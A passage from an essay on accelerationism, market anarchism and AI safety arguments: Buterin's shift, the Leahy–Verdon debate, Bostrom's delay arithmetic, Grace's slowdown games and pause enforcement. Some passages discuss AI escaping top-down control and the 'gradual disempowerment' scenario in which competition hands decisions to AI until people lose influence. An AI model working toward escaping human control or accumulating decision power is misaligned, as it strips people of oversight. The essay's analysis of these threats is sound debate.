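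That overstates what testing would do, since a developer could pass the tests. But the same test would affect developers of open and closed models differently. A company that finds a fault in a closed model can change or withdraw it, while nobody can recall an open model after people have copied it. This is a reason to test open models more carefully before release, but it might also make the tests harder for their developers to pass. Both sides had money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open one.

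Buterin has since sided more clearly with the open developers. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he expresses sympathy for open-weight laboratories in China and elsewhere, and says he finds it hard to take seriously the charge that they are "distillation attackers". The essay is mainly a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, who wants to leave room for what he calls Plan C, in which the companies that care most about safety would race ahead, pause at the last moment to make their AI safe, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up.

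Buterin answers with a distinction from one of Alexander's older essays. Violence is a "symmetric" weapon because it works equally well for good and bad people, whereas logical argument is "asymmetric" because it works better for people who are right. Buterin thinks Plan C is symmetric, since any company that believes itself to be good could adopt it. If several did, each might see the others as the danger, which would produce an arms race (EconoTimes, *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*, 2026).

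The same security problems are the best evidence that some companies should have a lead. Mowshowitz argues that new AI abilities could have terrifying consequences if closed American models weren't well ahead of the rest. A lead of a few months would give maintainers time to repair the flaws that the leading models find, if they had enough people.

Buterin now wants open models alongside widely distributed defences, cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight. He seems to have lost hope in a pause. Dobler (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin warnt*, reports that around the time of Devcon, Ethereum's developer conference, Buterin called trying to slow AI down hopeless. In 2025 he had wanted the world to have an emergency switch ready, and one could still be worth having before anyone agrees to use it. But three international bodies and every AI chipmaker would have to cooperate to create it, which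 seems unlikely if he is right that slowing AI down is hopeless.

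## How AI safety advocates answered the case for speed

AI safety advocates are researchers and campaigners who hold that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that its development needs safeguards or delay. Many of them still want to try to slow AI down, though Buterin now calls this hopeless. Safety advocates have answered effective accelerationism (e/acc) by name, and sometimes Nick Land, but seldom the anarchist texts. Several of their arguments apply to the anarchists anyway. One, about what happens to people in a competitive economy that no longer needs their work, is harder for a market anarchist to answer than for a follower of e/acc.

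### Near misses with the anarchists

On LessWrong, where many safety advocates write, a commenter in 2026 described meeting radical leftists who want AI to advance as fast as possible. They hope that speed will give today's powerful people less chance to use AI to make their power permanent. Another commenter thought this was a right-wing argument, because it treats officials and managers as the main threat. Someone replied by suggesting that these leftists may fear companies more than governments, which would put them closer to Buterin's d/acc than to e/acc. But the person replying also supposed that they want more government regulation, and so wasn't describing anarchists. The commenters mostly discussed which political camp the view belongs to, and said much less about whether speed would weaken anyone's hold on power.

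In Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again*, the essayist recalls telling Land that people had to make sure the whole system kept serving human purposes. Land politely called the essayist a "monkey socialist". The essayist now thinks Land was mostly right about where capitalism is heading, but refuses to join in. As an example of going too far, the essayist cites a "black paper" on gender acceleration, one of the varieties of accelerationism Kronic listed. The paper's author welcomes AI's escape from top-down control into open source and hacker culture. The essayist thinks that people who give themselves up to a global process lose what power they had, and that life works best in units small enough to look after their own interests.

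The essayist accepts that ambitious people pursuing their own plans may cause human extinction, and calls this "part of the game". The essay's advice about how to live is decent, but it does nothing about that danger and is closer to individualist anarchism than to AI safety.

### Motives and arguments on the forums

Much of the discussion on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum was about why anyone would join e/acc. Some commenters attributed its appeal to a backlash against moralising left-wing politics. Others thought its supporters were expressing a mood through memes because they had no worked-out position, or that they liked playing the villain. Several advised ignoring the movement, until Garry Tan and other executives adopted the label and silence began to look risky.

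These readings probably fit some of e/acc's supporters, but they have no bearing on whether AI should go faster, since people can support a good policy for bad reasons. Other commenters found a much simpler reason for wanting speed. If the danger is tiny, each year of delay lets people die whom AI could have cured, and opposing AI looks like opposing penicillin. On this account, the two sides disagree mainly about how likely a disaster is.

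One EA Forum writer challenged the optimism behind the low estimates, which rests on technology having made human life much better. The writer agreed that technology had helped the people who possessed it, but said it had gone badly for people enslaved by better-equipped empires and for the animals humans farm. When the weaker side recovered some freedom, it often depended on the stronger side's mercy. If AI surpasses people, they may end up in the position of the animals. The comparison is imperfect, because people train AI and can try to make it care about them, while chickens had no part in designing humans, but it does show that technology's good record reflects how its owners fared.

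By 2026 the movement was fading. The LessWrong post *The slow death of the accelerationist* attributes the decline to the movement's success. Belief in AI had set e/acc's members apart, but once everyone agreed that AI mattered, the label no longer distinguished them. A commenter added that e/acc had tied itself to Trump's movement and got the unregulated industry it wanted. The commenter also raised a good objection to e/acc's theory, which presents "transhumanist anarcho-capitalism" as evolution in action and regulators as interfering with nature. Evolution produced the regulators too, so e/acc's supporters need to explain why they aren't part of nature as well.

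### Leahy against Verdon

In early 2024 Verdon debated Connor Leahy, the founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, in *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*, an episode of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. They argued for almost three hours about war, morality, regulation and whether anyone should be free to publish the designs of the F-16 fighter jet.

Leahy spent much of the first hour of the debate on whether society should ban any technologies. *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, notes by a viewer who leans towards e/acc in practice, describes Verdon as dodging fairly direct questions before he accepted that there might be some. That concession matters because Verdon then needs to show that advanced AI isn't one of them, which a general defence of technology can't do.

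Zvi Mowshowitz complained in his review, *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, that Verdon kept switching between modest and sweeping claims. He still found that he, Verdon and Leahy saw the world in surprisingly similar ways. The debate was polite, but afterwards on Twitter Verdon accused Leahy of having called for violence. Leahy had been arguing that a society must limit competition. Mowshowitz defended him, saying that law is such a limit and that people sleep soundly because armed men keep the peace.

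An anarchist would accept Leahy's point but reject Mowshowitz's defence of it. Market anarchists also want bounds on competition, since they don't think a trader may rob or kill a rival, but they deny that only a state can enforce those bounds. Leahy's question therefore applies to them too, and it becomes more pressing if a rival might release an AI that endangers everybody.

### How much delay is safety worth?

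Long before e/acc existed, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) started with what looks like an overwhelming case for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, then 10²³ people could live there at once. Settling it a century later would mean roughly that many fewer lives, or more than ten trillion fewer for every second of delay.

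But a delay loses only the earliest of those lives, while extinction loses all of them. Suppose the galaxies stay habitable for a billion years. Waiting ten years then gives up a hundred-millionth of the total. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth of it, as much as would be lost by waiting ten million years. Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants the largest possible sum of happy lives should make safety their first, second, third and fourth priority. This answers Jezos and bayeslord by appealing to a goal they share, the spread of intelligence to the stars.

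The argument depends almost entirely on valuing people who don't exist yet as much as people alive today. The table shows how long a delay would be worth accepting to raise humanity's chance of surviving AI from 80 to 81 per cent, under three views of whose lives count.

| Whose lives count | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
| Everyone who could live over the next billion years, equally | About 12 million years |
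| The same people, but lives count for 1 per cent less with each year that passes | About 15 months |
| Only people alive now, who have 40 years left without AI and 1,400 with it | About 6 months |

The figures of 40 and 1,400 years come from Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he considers the question only from the standpoint of people now alive. A successful superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's. At that rate, the average person would live another 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability p of killing everyone, the average person can expect 1,400 × (1 − p) more years, which exceeds the 40 expected without it as long as p is below 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

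Waiting can still be worthwhile if researchers use the time to make the AI safer. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. After one year the chance of survival rises from 80 to 82 per cent, an improvement of one part in 40. But someone with 40 years left has about a 1 in 40 chance of dying during that year, so the gain and the loss almost cancel out. Bostrom puts the best delay in this case at about eight months, and at more than nine years if the starting risk is 50 per cent. He thinks safety researchers will learn most once they have the real system to study, so in many of his scenarios the best plan is to develop it quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it.

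This shocked people who had learned to worry about extinction from Bostrom. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objected that Bostrom had left out future generations and everything people care about besides their own wellbeing. Haggstrom thinks most people would be appalled by an offer of a thousand years of life in exchange for even a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone in 2030. He also accused Bostrom of leaving himself an excuse, because he can always say that he was only exploring one point of view. Bostrom does say in his own paper that his models imply no particular policy, which is a fair defence of the arithmetic. But it doesn't answer Haggstrom's main complaint, that the paper contains nothing about asking people for their consent.

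Counting future lives also creates a problem for safety advocates. A comment under *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* said that utilitarian effective altruists more or less have to agree with e/acc that humanity isn't special. Bostrom's higher estimate in 2003, about 10²⁹ lives lost for every second of delay, counts simulated minds running on computers. If an AI killed everyone and then filled the galaxies with happy machines, the first row of the table would show little loss. Someone who objects to that outcome must value the people alive today, and the third row shows that valuing them can also be a reason to hurry.

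### Has anyone ever held a technology back?

These calculations matter only if someone can slow AI down. Garton and Berger doubted that collective action could steer such a process, and until about 2022 many safety advocates hardly considered trying to slow AI. Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, found this strange. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she observed that her colleagues were willing to try to build a superintelligence that was perfectly good but thought it unrealistic to ask people to stop building a dangerous one.

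Grace listed valuable technologies that people have held back over worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear power, human cloning and geoengineering. In the 1970s the first researchers to splice DNA organised a moratorium on their own work, followed by guidelines that ruled out certain experiments. Economic pressure to develop a technology can also be weaker than it looks. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year.

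AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, later looked at some of these cases more closely. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) drew lessons from studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), one form of geoengineering, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, could stop global warming for $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and by mid-century the benefits could be a thousand times the cost. Countries hold back because there is too little research to show that the risks are small. This is largely because most climate scientists oppose such research, which makes it hard to fund, and because environmental groups campaign against particular experiments.

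This is awkward for unconditional accelerationists. It should encourage anarchists, though, because much of the restraint came from disapproval within a profession and from activists, without a world government. Grace makes the same point with everyday examples, such as the fact that hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, although many people think they look better. But states often played some part, as when China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of human babies.

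The cases are weaker evidence about AI in two respects. Nobody was earning billions from geoengineering when scientists turned against it, whereas AI companies already have customers, investors and political allies. Restraint can also be a mistake. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that countries that turned away from nuclear power gave up $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and between 1,000 and 10,000 lives. Andreessen uses nuclear power as his warning against caution, so the two sides draw on some of the same history. That history is fairly good evidence that people can slow a technology down, but much weaker evidence that they choose the right technologies to slow.

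A common objection to slowing down is that a less careful rival would then win the race. Grace replies that AI development may not be a race. In one of her simplified games, two developers own 10 units each, and building an advanced AI costs 1 unit. A developer who builds alone takes everything the other has. But if anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance of a disaster that destroys what both own. The table shows the first developer's average result.

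| | The other developer stops | The other developer builds |
|---|---|---|
| The first developer stops | 0 | −10 |
| The first developer builds | −1 | −6 |

Each developer does best by copying the other, so if both have stopped, neither has a reason to start again. With these numbers, this holds when the chance of disaster is between 45 and 90 per cent. Below 45 per cent, building is the better choice whatever the other developer does, and the game becomes an ordinary arms race. Grace admits that she made up the figures and that extinction is much worse than the loss they assume. If each developer loses 100 units in a disaster instead of 10, stopping together becomes stable once the risk exceeds about 8 per cent. In the surveys she cites, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10 per cent, a range that includes this threshold.

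The real situation is worse than the game, which has only two players who agree about the odds. If ten developers disagree, the most optimistic one can start building and decide for everyone. Grace advises talking to rivals and trying to change their minds before assuming that they will race. In another of her models, a rival is racing and half of any safety work also benefits that rival. A developer then does best by putting all its effort into safety, even if it loses the race.

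### An economy that doesn't need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a catastrophe that could happen without any AI rebelling or even disobeying. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people to function. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. This dependence weakens as AI takes over the work. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions that machines make faster and more cheaply will lose business to one that doesn't, so companies gradually hand over more decisions. People might still vote and shop but have less and less effect on what happens. Their loss of influence in one area would also spread to others, since whoever has economic power can use it to influence politics and culture.

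A market anarchist can't answer this by abolishing privilege. Tucker expected free competition to raise wages until they equalled what labour produced. If a machine can do a clerk's work for £1 an hour, an hour of the clerk's labour produces something worth about £1, so she could receive the full product of her labour and still be unable to pay for food.

The obvious reply is that she should own part of the machine. Carson's cooperatives and mutual societies could hold machines in common and share the income, and machines would be cheaper without patents. That might keep everyone comfortable, but they could still lose control. Suppose two cooperatives each have £100 million of machines that earn 10 per cent a year. The first pays half its earnings to its members and reinvests the rest. The second leaves its decisions to an AI, which reinvests everything. After 50 years the first owns about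 £1.1 billion of machines and the second about £11.7 billion. This gap arises without patents, subsidies or bad intentions. The first cooperative's members are far richer than when they started, but they own only 9 per cent of the two cooperatives' machines, and the second cooperative can outbid them for land and electricity.

Like Land's feedback loop, the example assumes that returns never fall. But it shows that competition can favour organisations that spend little on people, even without help from a state. Land would welcome this process, while Kulveit and colleagues treat the prospect as a permanent disaster.

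Agorism and strikes would also become much less effective. A government funded by taxes from data centres would lose little revenue if everyone else traded in secret, and a company with no workers can't have a strike.

The argument depends on machines taking over almost all valuable work. If customers still prefer human nurses, teachers or musicians, people will keep some bargaining power. AI could also strengthen individuals by letting one person check a government's accounts or run a business that used to need twenty people. Gillis would expect this, and cheap open models make it more likely. But competition would still reward those who let AI decide. People could agree to limit how much they hand over to AI, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss limits on AI's influence among their remedies. However, someone would have to enforce such limits against whoever gained most by breaking them.

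### Who would enforce a pause?

Both e/acc's supporters and market anarchists reply that regulation would protect the large firms. They are right about licences and expensive tests, which can keep competitors out, but a cap on how capable anyone's models may be can help smaller firms catch up. Suppose the leading developer scores 100 on some measure of ability, a follower scores 60, and each gains 20 points a year. Without a cap, the follower stays 40 points behind, but if nobody may go above 100, it catches up in two years.

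A pause could therefore weaken the leaders. The anarchist can answer that officials will grant exemptions and companies with friends in government will get them. Bostrom similarly warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a pause that exempts national security would push the work into the military, where fewer people can see it and it could help someone seize or concentrate power. He also warns that enforcing a pause might require a control apparatus strong enough to move the future in "a more totalitarian direction".

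Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls on governments to enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Bostrom points out that the ban would cover research into better algorithms as well as computing infrastructure. Inspectors can find a data centre because it is enormous and uses as much electricity as a town, but an algorithm can be a few pages of mathematics on someone's laptop. Stopping people from writing it would take a kind of policing that no anarchist could accept and most liberals would dislike. Leaving algorithms out of the ban would also be risky, since better ones let people do more with fewer chips. In the extreme case Bostrom mentions, a pause holds until dangerous models can run on ordinary home computers and nobody can control them any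 longer.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and strong public support for building it. In principle, the ban would be temporary. Bostrom objects to such proposals because a temporary pause can become permanent, and because he thinks a pause is most useful late, once researchers have the finished system. But a late pause requires developers to stop when they have the most to gain from continuing.

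Several safety advocates share the anarchists' fear of concentrated power. Haggstrom worries that the head of a single company could start an irreversible change without asking anyone. He names Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who himself lists concentration of power among AI's main risks. Mowshowitz spent much of a 2026 podcast, Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, on whether it would be worse for one group to control the most advanced AI or for many to have it. He sees serious dangers in both and wants the leading developers to slow down. E/acc's supporters prefer wide access, and Reason's 2024 interview *Guillaume Verdon* raises the idea of a "Second Amendment for AI", modelled on the US constitutional right to own guns.

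Supporters of speed had the advantage in Washington in the autumn of 2026, since Trump had ruled out any slowdown. Safety advocates were divided over whether to seek a ban, a slower pace or a short pause at the end.

Haggstrom proposes that nobody should build a superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. An anarchist can't easily accept majority consent, because anarchists deny that a majority can consent for everyone else. But a developer who goes ahead without asking imposes a risk of death on billions of people. If the risk is anywhere near what the surveyed researchers estimate, the anarchist objection to being ruled without consent applies to the developer at least as strongly as to an inspector who comes to stop the work.
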